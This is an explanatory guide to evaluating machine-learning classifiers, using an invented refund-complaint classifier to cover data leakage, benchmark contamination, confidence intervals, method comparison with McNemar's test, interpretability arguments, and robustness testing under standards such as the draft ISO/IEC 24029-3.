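The total cannot be used to estimate an overall error rate because it depends on where people have looked. The share of papers with problems also varies widely between reviews. A review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one in neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the total is a vast underestimate, since systematic searches often find leakage in most of the papers they sample.

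Kapoor and Narayanan also measured how much leakage can change a result. They found 12 papers on predicting civil wars that came with complete code and data. Four of these reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, and all four had leakage. After correction, the complex models did no better in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

As simple precautions, the company could split its complaints before any other processing, keep each customer's complaints on one side of the split, and test on complaints newer than the training data. It also has to check whether each input would be available when a new complaint arrives. An outsider can hardly verify any of this from an accuracy figure alone, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that even a detailed written account cannot be checked without the code and data.

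### Fresh test sets for old benchmarks

By the late 2010s, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade, and many suspected that the models had adapted to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of web photographs. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, including the image sources and the instructions for the people who checked the labels.

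Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error could not explain these drops, because the confidence intervals extended only about one point either side. Repeated use of the old test sets was also an unlikely cause. Newer models had more opportunity to adapt to the old images, yet they lost less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

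Later studies mostly supported this. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose creators prepared 60,000 test images in the 1990s but distributed only 10,000. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the other 50,000, which no published model could have adapted to. One network's error rate rose from 0.82% on the distributed digits to 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, which is about a third more errors but only a quarter of a point less accuracy.

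*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains most of why the new ImageNet photographs were harder. Recht and colleagues had matched old and new images by the share of people who agreed that a photograph showed the named object. With few judges per image, some unclear photographs got high scores by luck and entered the new set. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image and found average agreement of 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

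A study of about a hundred prediction contests on the website Kaggle found little sign that contestants had adapted their models to the public test data, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021).

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that a test set stays reliable for fewer submissions when developers see separate scores for many criteria. The necessary size of the test set grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions when there are a few criteria, but with the square root of that number when there are enough. Going from 100 to 10,000 submissions doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten.

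Test questions can also appear in a language model's training data, which includes huge amounts of web text. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems to match a popular maths test. People could barely tell the new problems from the old ones and solved them at a similar speed. Some language models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

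The problem persists. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found that some publicly available models could reproduce complete test questions and their answers. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. One remedy is to keep the test data secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that does this (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*).

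### What the interval leaves out

The invented classifier's interval of 92.5% to 95.5% covers only sampling error, which is the chance variation in which of all similar complaints ended up in the test set. It assumes that the labels are right. If the company's investigators had misjudged 30 of the 1,000 complaints, the share of answers that were actually correct could be anywhere from 91% to 97%, a wider range than the interval. The interval also assumes that there was no leakage and that the developer did not use the test set to choose the model.

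The interval describes one trained model, so it does not show how much accuracy would change after retraining. It also does not account for new kinds of complaint, or for typing errors unless the test set happened to contain them in realistic numbers.

A large test set does not solve these problems. In the experiment by Recht and colleagues, ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the original ImageNet test images, with an interval of 77.9% to 78.7%. On the new photographs it scored 67.0%. Testing it on more of the original images would have narrowed the interval but not moved it closer to 67%.

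## Showing that a learning method suits the task

An interval around 94% shows how accurate a model probably is, but not whether its developer chose a suitable learning method. A far simpler method might have reached 93% at a much lower cost, with reasons that a customer could follow. The developer can only find out by trying the simpler method and recording the results.

### Five steps that an outsider can check

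For the invented complaint classifier, a justification could follow these steps:

1. State the constraints. The company has 4,000 labelled complaints for development, mostly free text. Refusing a refund to an honest customer costs it more than paying a false claim. Customers may ask for reasons, and the system has to run on the company's own servers.
2. Name the candidates, including a baseline. Here they are the keyword rules that staff already use, logistic regression on word counts, boosted trees on the same counts, and an adapted language model.
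3. Tune each candidate with equal effort, using only the development data.
4. Compare the candidates on the same cases, with the metric and the smallest worthwhile gain fixed beforehand. The company might decide that the language model has to beat logistic regression by two percentage points to justify its running costs.
5. Record why each of the others lost, with the figures.

An outsider can check such a record because each step produces written evidence, such as a dated list of candidates or a log of the settings tried. Fixing the smallest worthwhile gain in advance matters most, because otherwise a team that likes its language model can call any lead decisive. The company should use cross-validation to choose the best candidate, then compare only that candidate with the baseline on the test set.

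### AMLAS and the ICO's guidance as templates

Two published procedures cover much of this topic. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York. AMLAS produces a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting.

The developer chooses the learning method in the fourth stage. They decide which type of model suits the safety requirements, record the reasons in a "model development log", and test every candidate on data not used to build it. The safety case must then support separate claims that the type of model is appropriate, that the developer tuned it properly, and that the development process was sound. In the next stage, testers use further data that the development team has never seen.

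AMLAS lets developers base their choice of learning method on expert knowledge and past experience. A team could therefore truthfully write that neural networks have a good record on video images, and never train anything simpler. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of the learning process*, suggest four properties to consider when listing constraints: performance, robustness, reusability and interpretability.

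The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, starts from the people a decision affects. Its *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* tells organisations to consider their sector's standards, the possible harm and the kind of data. For data about people's behaviour or social circumstances, they should prioritise interpretable models. "Black box" models, like neural networks and random forests, may suit tasks such as image or speech recognition. An organisation that picks one should document its deliberations and have tools that explain individual results well enough.

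The ICO also suggests measuring the existing system's performance and interpretability as a baseline. In the complaint example, that system would be the keyword rules. The ICO reports that some banks and insurers train an opaque "challenger" model on the same data as the interpretable model they use, and compare the two to see how much accuracy they are giving up.

| Step | AMLAS | ICO guidance |
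|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Safety requirements, plus limits such as hardware cost | Sector, impact on people, kind of data |
| Simple baseline | Not explicitly required | Existing system suggested as baseline |
| Tuning | Developer argues that tuning was appropriate | No rule on equal effort |
| Comparison | Every candidate tested on data not used to build it | Old system against new; optional challenger models |
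| Record | Model development log | Deliberations behind a black-box choice |

A company that combined the two would have most of the five steps, though neither template requires equal tuning.

The ICO guidance may change soon. Two publications by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute cover its status: *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI* describes it as good practice, not a statutory code, and a notice on *Explaining decisions made with AI* announces a review because of a 2025 data protection law. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO must now write a statutory code, which the law firm does not expect to take effect until 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still refers to the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

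### What equal effort means

Most learning methods have settings that the developer chooses by trial and error, such as the number of trees in a boosted model. If the developer carefully tunes the preferred method but not the baseline, comparing them mainly measures the effect of tuning.

The public benchmark TabArena shows how large this effect can be. It compares methods on 51 real data tables, with default settings and after tuning, and gives each version an Elo rating, as in chess. A version rated 400 points above another beats it about ten times out of eleven. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the ratings of 99 entries as of the end of October 2026. The figures below are for the 38 classification tables. "Tuned" also includes *ensembling*, which combines the outputs of several tuned versions.

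| | Default | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,225 | 1,365 |
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,233 | 1,464 |

With default settings, the two methods perform almost equally well. When both are fully tuned, the neural network leads by about 100 points, which means it wins 64% of the time. If a developer tuned only the neural network, it would lead by almost 240 points and win about 80% of the time.

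Ensembling needs the same care as tuning. *Position* (2026) highlights TabArena's finding that methods reach their full potential only when ensembled. *FTFM* (2026), which introduces another model for tables, therefore compares it with rival models twice, once without any ensembling and once using the rivals' published ensembled results.

Equal effort has no single definition. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark of 142 tables called BeyondArena, tried 25 random configurations of each older method within a four-hour limit. It did not tune the newest neural networks, but allowed two of them twelve hours because four were too few for large tables. A developer can defend several rules for equal effort, provided the record states how many settings, how much computing time and how much staff time each candidate received. Staff time is the easiest to overlook. Three weeks spent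 rewording a language model's instructions count as tuning, and the inputs to the logistic regression deserve comparable attention.

### Comparing two models on the same complaints

Suppose the language model gets 940 of the 1,000 test complaints right and logistic regression gets 925. Because both models answered the same complaints, the developer can count where they differ:

| | Logistic regression right | Logistic regression wrong |
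|---|---|---|
| Language model right | 900 | 40 |
| Language model wrong | 25 | 35 |

The 935 complaints on which both models were right or both were wrong do not favour either of them. Everything depends on the other 65. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The difference between the two counts would then vary around zero with a standard deviation of √65, or about 8.1. *McNemar's test* divides the observed difference by this number:

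(40 − 25)/√(40 + 25) = 15/√65 ≈ 1.86

Equally accurate models would produce a statistic beyond the usual threshold of 1.96, in either direction, only about 5% of the time. They would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 about 6% of the time by this approximation, or 8% by an exact coin-toss calculation, so the test does not settle which model to choose.

It does not show that the models are equally good either. The 95% confidence interval for the language model's lead runs from −0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, so the lead could be anything from zero to twice what the company observed. The company had asked for a gain of two points, which the data neither establish nor rule out.

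Pairing the answers still helped, because both models tend to fail on the same difficult complaints and pairing removes that shared variation. If the developer had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of complaints, the statistic would have been only 1.34.

A larger test would help more. If the language model's true lead is 1.5 points and the models disagree as often as they did here, the company would need about 2,300 complaints for an 80% chance of passing the threshold. It has to fix that number in advance, because a team that keeps adding complaints until the statistic passes 1.96 will find "significant" differences between equally good models far more than 5% of the time.

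The company can read the 65 complaints while it waits for more data. If most of the 25 that only logistic regression got right came from honest customers, the language model might cost the company more than it saves, despite being more accurate.

McNemar's test compares two trained models on unaltered complaints. One model's lead over the other might change if the developer retrained either model, and typing errors might even reverse it. BeyondArena accounts for the variation from retraining by splitting its smallest tables into training and test data in 60 ways and training every method afresh on each split.

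The split also has to match the intended use. TabArena fixes its splits before any method runs so that all methods are tested on identical data (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026), but a fixed split can still be unsuitable for that use. For two tables in which several rows belonged to the same group, the BeyondArena researchers replaced grouped splits with random ones. Agreement between the old and new method rankings was 0.49 and 0.60, on a scale where 1 means an identical order. A company that let the same customers appear on both sides of the split could therefore pick the wrong method as well as overstate its accuracy.

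### Do complex methods earn their place?

A developer can use results from other tasks to decide which methods are worth trying. For years, these results favoured simple methods more than many developers expected. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 clinical studies that compared logistic regression with machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference in performance was zero. In the 137 with a high risk, machine learning did clearly better, by the equivalent of raising an AUC from 0.75 to about 0.81. Kapoor and Narayanan found much the same pattern in civil-war prediction, where the advantage of complex models mostly disappeared once they had corrected the data leakage.

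In the Fragile Families Challenge, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and eviction. The best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. They predicted only slightly better than a regression with four inputs. A more flexible method can improve predictions only a little if the data contain little information about the outcome.

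For tables, the evidence has since shifted. A *tabular foundation model* is a large neural network trained in advance, usually on millions of artificial tables. It takes a new table's labelled rows as input, much as a chatbot takes a prompt, and predicts the labels of the remaining rows without further training. TabPFN was the first to become widely used. *TabArena* (2025) found that these models matched or beat boosted trees on small datasets, and that other recent neural networks also matched or beat boosted trees.

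By October 2026, foundation models held the top places in the ratings Cheng and colleagues print, and linear methods were near the bottom. TabArena also reports the average drop in error from switching from a given method to the best method for each table. On the classification tables, the drop is 32% for tuned linear models, 20% for tuned XGBoost and 4% for the top-rated LimiX-2. These gains are large, although "error" here mostly means 1 minus the AUC, not the share of wrong answers.

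In the BeyondArena tests of June 2026, foundation models clearly outperformed older methods on half of the 142 tables and matched the best of them on another fifth. But tuned older methods won on most tables with over 100,000 training rows and on those where the model had to handle new groups, such as customers or hospitals it had never seen. Several of the researchers had helped build the foundation models in the test, so they had no incentive to exaggerate these weaknesses. Newer foundation models have since taken most of the top places in BeyondArena's ranking for tables with numerical outcomes, but an overall rating does not show whether they still do worse than older methods on new groups.

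A method can also do better on one measure and no better on another. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risk was known, which made it possible to check *calibration*, meaning whether about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. TabPFN-3.5 was as close to the true risk as a stabilised form of logistic regression in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and closer in the other four, which all had only 200 patients and a rare outcome. However, the margin for counting two methods as equal was wide, and in 12 scenarios even perfect predictions counted as no better than logistic regression. A hospital that needs trustworthy probabilities should compare calibration directly instead of inferring it from an Elo rating.

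Published scores from separate studies are a poor substitute for such comparisons. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (2026), a review of clinical prediction, found typical scores of 0.78 to 0.80 for logistic regression and 0.83 to 0.87 for boosted trees. According to the review, these differences cannot be credited to the method, because the studies also differ in disease, sample size, inputs and metrics. The review also found neural networks that ranked patients well but performed very badly when a threshold was used to turn their scores into decisions.

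Most of this evidence concerns tables of numbers and categories, so it gives only limited guidance for free-text complaints. One result from BeyondArena is closer to the example. The researchers converted text into numbers with either a large language model or TF-IDF, an old technique that counts words and gives rare ones more weight. The language model worked better for short texts. TF-IDF usually gave better predictions for long ones, although the researchers kept only 32 numbers per text from the language model. A complaint can run to several paragraphs, so a baseline built on word counts is worth the small effort.

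### The no-free-lunch theorem

Developers sometimes cite David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorem* (1996) to argue that no general ranking of learning methods is possible. The theorem states that all learning methods have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs if every conceivable task is given equal weight.

For example, suppose a complaint has only three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible combinations. The training data contain the correct label, genuine or false, for five of them. The three unseen combinations can be labelled in 2³ = 8 ways. Whatever a method predicts for an unseen combination, it will be right under four of these labellings and wrong under the other four. Its accuracy on the unseen combinations, averaged over the eight labellings, is therefore 50%, the same as that of a coin toss or a method that always predicts the opposite.

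The theorem depends on treating all eight labellings as equally likely. In real tasks they are not, because similar complaints usually have the same status. A method that assumes this regularity will beat guessing, and some methods will beat others on most tasks that people care about. The theorem therefore does not justify skipping the comparison of methods.

A method's advantage therefore always comes from assumptions that fit the task. A developer can justify a choice with a testable reason, such as "word order matters in these complaints, and word counts discard it", but not with the claim that neural networks are the most powerful method. The role of assumptions is unusually easy to see in tabular foundation models, because the artificial tables used to train them reflect assumptions about what real tables look like. When Cheng and colleagues improved only those artificial tables, their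 model gained 228 Elo points on TabArena's numerical prediction tasks.

### The case for interpretable models

If two methods are about equally accurate, the choice may depend on whether the model must be explained. Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead*, argues that methods are often this close in accuracy. For tables with meaningful columns, Rudin sees little difference in accuracy between complex methods and much simpler ones once the data has been carefully prepared. A separate explanation of a black box also has to be wrong in places, since an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary.

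Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. COMPAS relies on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of completed forms will contain an error. Someone checking a three-line rule can see whether an error matters, but this is much harder with COMPAS because its formula is secret.

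The theoretical part of the argument uses the *Rashomon set*. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For a given family of models, the set contains every model f whose error L(f) is close to the lowest achievable:

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

Here f* is the best model in the family and θ is the extra error that the developer is willing to accept. Rudin argues that if many different models fit the data almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand. This argument makes a simple model plausible but doesn't guarantee one, so a developer still has to search for it, which can be computationally hard. If several very different methods get similar scores, as the language model and logistic regression did on the complaints, that is a sign the search may succeed.

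Critics reply that the argument for interpretable models is weaker for images and speech, because single pixels and sound samples mean nothing to a person. The ICO accepts black-box models for such tasks. Rudin answers that developers can build partly interpretable networks for these tasks too, such as one that classifies a bird by comparing its parts with stored examples.

A simple formula may also be hard to read. Logistic regression on 5,000 different words has 5,000 weights, and the ICO notes that how interpretable a regression is depends on the number of inputs. The company could still list the words that counted most for or against a particular complaint, and that list would accurately reflect the model's exact calculation.

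Seeing how a model works does not always help its users. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), people who could see a simple model's workings predicted its output better but were worse at noticing its serious mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The Rashomon set is also a problem for every justification based on accuracy, because equally accurate models can treat the same person differently and can differ in stability. A developer therefore needs a further reason for choosing one of them. In the complaint example, the two models gave different verdicts on 65 of 1,000 complaints. Since the gap in accuracy may be zero, the developer should have to justify choosing the language model, which costs more to run and gives customers less of an explanation.

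### When the developer did not train the model

A company that adapts a general-purpose language model cannot explain how the original developer trained it. The company usually does not know exactly which texts were in the training data or why training produced the model's parameters. AMLAS offers limited help, since Paterson and colleagues say it mainly concerns traditional components such as image classifiers, not large language models.

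The company can still justify its own decisions. It chose this model over others, wrote the instructions, perhaps trained the model further on its own complaints, and set the threshold for calling a complaint false. It can test each decision against a simpler alternative, for example by comparing the model given only instructions with the same model after further training. If the further training brings no measurable improvement, the company should drop it. The company can also test logistic regression that uses the language model only to convert text into numbers.

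Testing the model on recent complaints the company has never published or sent to the model's supplier gives better evidence than a public benchmark, whose questions may have been in the model's training data.

Tests can also reveal default settings that do not suit the task. In Ebrahim's simulation, the foundation model TabICLv2 had a default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. With 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, its average predicted risk was only about 2.4%. In separate scenarios with 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, changing this setting removed about half of the model's calibration error. A user could find and correct such a fault with local data, without knowing how the developers trained the model.

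An organisation that buys a model must still account for the model's decisions under UK data protection law. Arnold & Porter stress that the organisation using the output remains responsible, citing tools that affect refunds and complaint handling as examples. The ICO suggests putting its questions about model choice to the vendor. In its report on advertising, the ICO adds that organisations need evidence about data sources and controls beyond labels and contractual assurances. If a vendor refuses to answer, the organisation should record which questions went unanswered and consider whether a model it could explain would suit the task.

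Its evidence also applies only to the version it tested. A supplier can replace a hosted model, sometimes without changing its name. The company should therefore use a fixed version if the supplier offers one, and repeat the comparison with logistic regression whenever the model changes. After several of these comparisons, the company will need a new test set.

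## Specifying perturbations and testing a sample of them

A model can outperform another in a careful comparison on unaltered complaints and still do worse when customers misspell or reword them. To check for this, the developer has to specify what must stay stable, which changes the model must withstand and how much loss is acceptable, then test a sample of those changes.

### Writing the requirement

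For "robustness of what", *Lost in Vagueness* recommends choosing a metric according to the harm that each kind of error causes. In a filter that selects videos for children, precision matters most, because letting one harmful video through is worse than leaving out several harmless ones. A system that detects shoplifters may need to maintain recall instead, if staff can tolerate some false alerts. The company in the invented example mainly fears refusing honest customers, so its requirement should limit both the increase in genuine complaints that the classifier flags and the drop in overall accuracy.

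Even similar systems can be tested for robustness to different changes. *Lost in Vagueness* compares two neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested a kidney-cancer network with six kinds of attack at three strengths each. They tested a tuberculosis network, trained on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, on X-rays from the United States. Both tests measured AUC before and after the change, but a good result in one would not be evidence of a good result in the other.

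A developer who samples changes must also decide how often each change should appear. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to common disturbances as the average of

P(f(c(x)) = y)

over changes c, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the real world. Here f is the model, c(x) the altered input and y the correct answer. The weights can decide the result. A sample that consists mostly of single-word synonyms will make a complaint classifier look more robust than a sample of complete rewrites, even if both come from the same perturbation set.

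The last part of the requirement is the tolerance, which is the largest acceptable deviation in the model's results. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical industries. The developer sets the tolerance for a given strength of perturbation, such as a certain change in brightness. A tool then alters the test data and compares the model's results with those on the original data. If the deviation is within the tolerance, the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly too large, the developer can weaken the perturbation until the model passes. This is a sensible way to find out what the model can withstand, provided the developer reports the weaker perturbation and does not claim to have met the original requirement.

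### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) circulated a draft international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 24029-3, in December 2025. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* page, but ISO still lists the standard as under development, so the text may change. The draft covers only neural networks, not logistic regression, although most of its measures would work for any model.

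The draft describes four properties that a developer can test:

- *Stability* means that the output does not change. For example, a tester can swap neighbouring characters in a text and check whether the classification stays the same.
- *Sensitivity* concerns how far the output or the model's confidence may move. If a tester adds a positive phrase to a text, a classifier of opinions should not become much less confident that the text is positive.
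- *Relevance* concerns which parts of the input influenced the output, and whether a person finds that influence acceptable. The draft warns that these judgements are subjective and hard to generalise from one input to others.
- *Reachability* applies to systems that act repeatedly, such as a robot. The tester checks whether a sequence of outputs can lead the system into a specified state, for instance a collision.

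The draft offers three main ways to judge robustness from test results. The developer can measure the *performance drop*, the difference between results under normal and altered conditions, which usually requires correct labels. The developer can also run a targeted test and calculate the share of cases that fail, which needs no labels if the test concerns only stability. The third way is to estimate the probability that a random perturbation makes the model violate the required property. The draft describes two further measures, based on how well the data separate into classes and on the geometry of the model's outputs, but recommends them only for comparing models.

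The developer must set a threshold for each of the three main measures before the assessment, taking into account the task, the context and existing good practice, and must justify the choice in the documentation. This rule prevents a provider from measuring a drop of six points and then declaring seven acceptable. However, a provider that sets no threshold when it first plans the system may set one during development, based on a baseline performance evaluation. An auditor should therefore compare the date of the threshold with the dates of the first robustness tests.

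The draft also requires developers to test perturbations separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. A complaint classifier might handle typing errors and dictated text, yet fail on a dictated complaint that the customer has hastily corrected by hand. After release, the organisation must regularly collect representative data and apply the same thresholds to them. The draft recommends another check when the model is moved to different hardware, because small rounding differences can alter its outputs.

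### Random changes to 5% of the words

AESIA (2025), the Spanish supervisory agency, gives an example close to the invented classifier. Its guide describes a system that helps police detect false crime reports. The provider's risk analysis found that a single keyword might cause the system to misclassify a report. The most serious error would be to classify a true report as false, since the police might then not handle it properly.

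To test for this, the provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports from its verification data. It uses a broad list of Spanish words to produce new versions of each report, randomly changing 5% of the words, or ten words in a 200-word report. It then compares the system's responses to the new versions with its responses to the originals.

The test takes little effort, and it would expose a system that relied heavily on one or two keywords. But random changes do not always preserve the right answer. If "took" becomes "returned" in "the man took my phone", the report no longer describes a theft. Many other replacements would produce nonsense that no citizen would write, so the flip rate might be a poor estimate of robustness on real reports.

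Another problem, specific to this task, is that whether a report is true depends on what happened, which nobody can determine from the text alone. If the test changes "my phone" to "my violin" in a true report, the new text describes a theft that never took place. It is unclear whether "true" is still the correct label, so a system that changes its verdict may not have made a mistake. The test therefore measures stability but not necessarily robustness.

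The provider could reduce these problems by leaving negations, numbers and key nouns unchanged, or by copying errors from real reports. It could also ask people to reword reports without changing any facts, then have someone else check a sample of the results. It should count true reports whose verdict changes to "false" separately from false reports whose verdict changes to "true", because the two errors differ in seriousness. AESIA's example does not specify how many versions of each report the provider should create or how many changed verdicts would be too many.

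### One rewording, then ten

Suppose the company in the invented example asks staff to reword each of its 1,000 test complaints ten times without changing any facts. It then runs both models from the earlier comparison on the originals and the reworded versions.

| | Language model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 940 | 925 |
| Right answers that one rewording turns wrong | 75 | 45 |
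| Wrong answers that one rewording turns right | 15 | 10 |
| Right after one rewording | 880 | 890 |
| Flip rate after one rewording | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Right on the original and all ten rewordings | 760 | 810 |

After one rewording, the language model's accuracy falls from 94% to 88%. This six-point drop understates how often the output changes, because the 15 corrected errors offset some of the 75 new ones. Wording the same complaint differently would have changed the verdict for 90 customers in 1,000.

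The rewording flips 8% of the language model's right answers but 25% of its wrong ones, perhaps because many of the wrong ones were low-confidence answers to begin with. The earlier formula assumes a single flip rate, so it would have predicted an accuracy of 86.1% instead of the measured 88%.

Suppose the company had set a maximum drop of five points. Because the same complaints appear before and after rewording, the standard error of the drop is

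√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

where b is the number of right answers lost, c the number gained and n the number of complaints. For the language model, this gives 0.93 points and a 95% interval of 4.2 to 7.8 points around the measured drop of 6. It fails the requirement, although its true drop might be just under five points. The interval for logistic regression runs from 2.1 to 4.9 points, so it passes even at the upper end.

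The ranking of the two models also reverses. After one rewording, logistic regression leads by only ten complaints. If the models still disagree on about 65 complaints, as they did on the originals, McNemar's statistic is 10/√65, or about 1.2, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The lead of 50 complaints under all ten rewordings is much more convincing. The language model fails on 240 complaints by this measure and logistic regression on 190, so they disagree on at most 430, and the statistic is at least 50/√430, or about 2.4, which exceeds the usual threshold of 1.96.

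The results for all ten rewordings also show that the failures are concentrated in the same 180 complaints. If each rewording independently turned 8% of the right answers wrong, only about 410 of the language model's 940 right answers would stay right under all ten, but 760 do. The developer can read the 180 complaints to find out what they have in common. The number that stay right can fall but not rise as staff add rewordings, so a provider that reports it has to state how many rewordings it tested.

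Overall accuracy can hide the change that matters most to the company. Suppose the language model starts with the error counts from the earlier rare-class example, catching 40 of 50 false complaints and wrongly flagging 50 genuine ones. Suppose also that 65 of the 75 lost answers are genuine complaints it now flags, and the other 10 are false ones it now misses. The 15 gained answers are 12 genuine complaints and 3 false ones. The model now wrongly flags 103 genuine complaints instead of 50, and its precision drops from 44% to 24%, although its accuracy has fallen by only six points.

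All these figures assume that the staff preserved the true status of every complaint. If 20 rewordings accidentally changed it, the language model's accuracy could be anywhere from 86% to 90%, as with wrong labels. Checking a random sample of rewordings shows whether such changes are common enough to be a serious concern.

### Corruption benchmarks

Image researchers can use standard collections of altered pictures instead of creating their own. Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known one, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 types of corruption to the photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The types include camera noise, several kinds of blur, fog, snow and heavy file compression. Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of every photograph.

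Simply averaging the error rates would give the most weight to the most damaging corruptions. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more completely than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each model with AlexNet. The *corruption error* for corruption c is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅)/(A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five levels of severity and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average over all 15 types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

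A model can get a low mCE just by making few errors on all images, clean or corrupted. The *relative* corruption error is meant to isolate the effect of the corruption by subtracting each model's error rate on clean images from its error rates on corrupted images before dividing.

| Model | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
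| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, but corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of progress in accuracy had barely changed robustness, though larger and more densely connected networks did better. DenseNet-121 was less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but had the lower mCE, so the reversal in the invented example also occurs with real models.

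For the two complaint models, logistic regression is the baseline and one rewording is the only level of severity. The language model's corruption error is 120/110, or 109%, and its relative error is (120 − 60)/(110 − 75), or 171%. The language model makes slightly more errors than logistic regression on reworded complaints, but rewording adds 60 errors to its original total, compared with 35 for logistic regression.

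The relative measure can make an inaccurate model look robust, because a model that is already wrong on most clean images has fewer right answers to lose. As with flip rates, a model that always gives the same answer would get a perfect score. Developers should therefore report the relative measure together with the error rate on clean images.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests much smaller changes. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slowly rotates or changes size. In the sequences that changed size, the network ResNet-18 gave a different answer in 15.6% of the steps from one frame to the next, or more than four times per sequence on average, although no single step noticeably changed the picture.

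It helps to check how such results define "flip rate". Hendrycks and Dietterich calculate it by dividing the share of a model's answers that change by the same share for AlexNet. ResNet-50's mean flip rate of 58.0% therefore means that its answers changed a little more than half as often as AlexNet's, not that they changed for 58% of images.

A change to a network can improve its results on ImageNet-C but worsen them on ImageNet-P. Adding batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, to the network VGG-19 reduced its mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made it less stable under the smaller changes in ImageNet-P. A provider that tested only heavy corruptions could miss this kind of instability.

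Developers cannot use these 2019 scores to rank today's image models, but the medical-image results described earlier show that blur can still seriously degrade performance.

A benchmark of this kind also loses much of its value if developers train on the corruptions it contains. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not make a network robust to other types. They therefore discourage training on the test corruptions and supply four extra corruptions for development. A company could do the same by having one group of staff write rewordings for development and another write those for the final test.

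The mCE also gives all 15 types equal weight, however often they occur in practice. A factory camera may never be exposed to snow but may often be out of focus, so its developer would learn more from an average weighted by how common each type is on site.

### Choosing a threshold

Published evidence gives developers little help in choosing a threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* supports earlier calls for guidance on acceptable values for different uses and risks. The ISO draft refers developers to existing knowledge and good practice but gives no figures. Awadid and Robert report that industrial partners tried the Confiance.ai procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual quality control, but the results are confidential. Providers therefore cannot easily find out how large a drop similar systems have shown, let alone how large a drop proved harmful.

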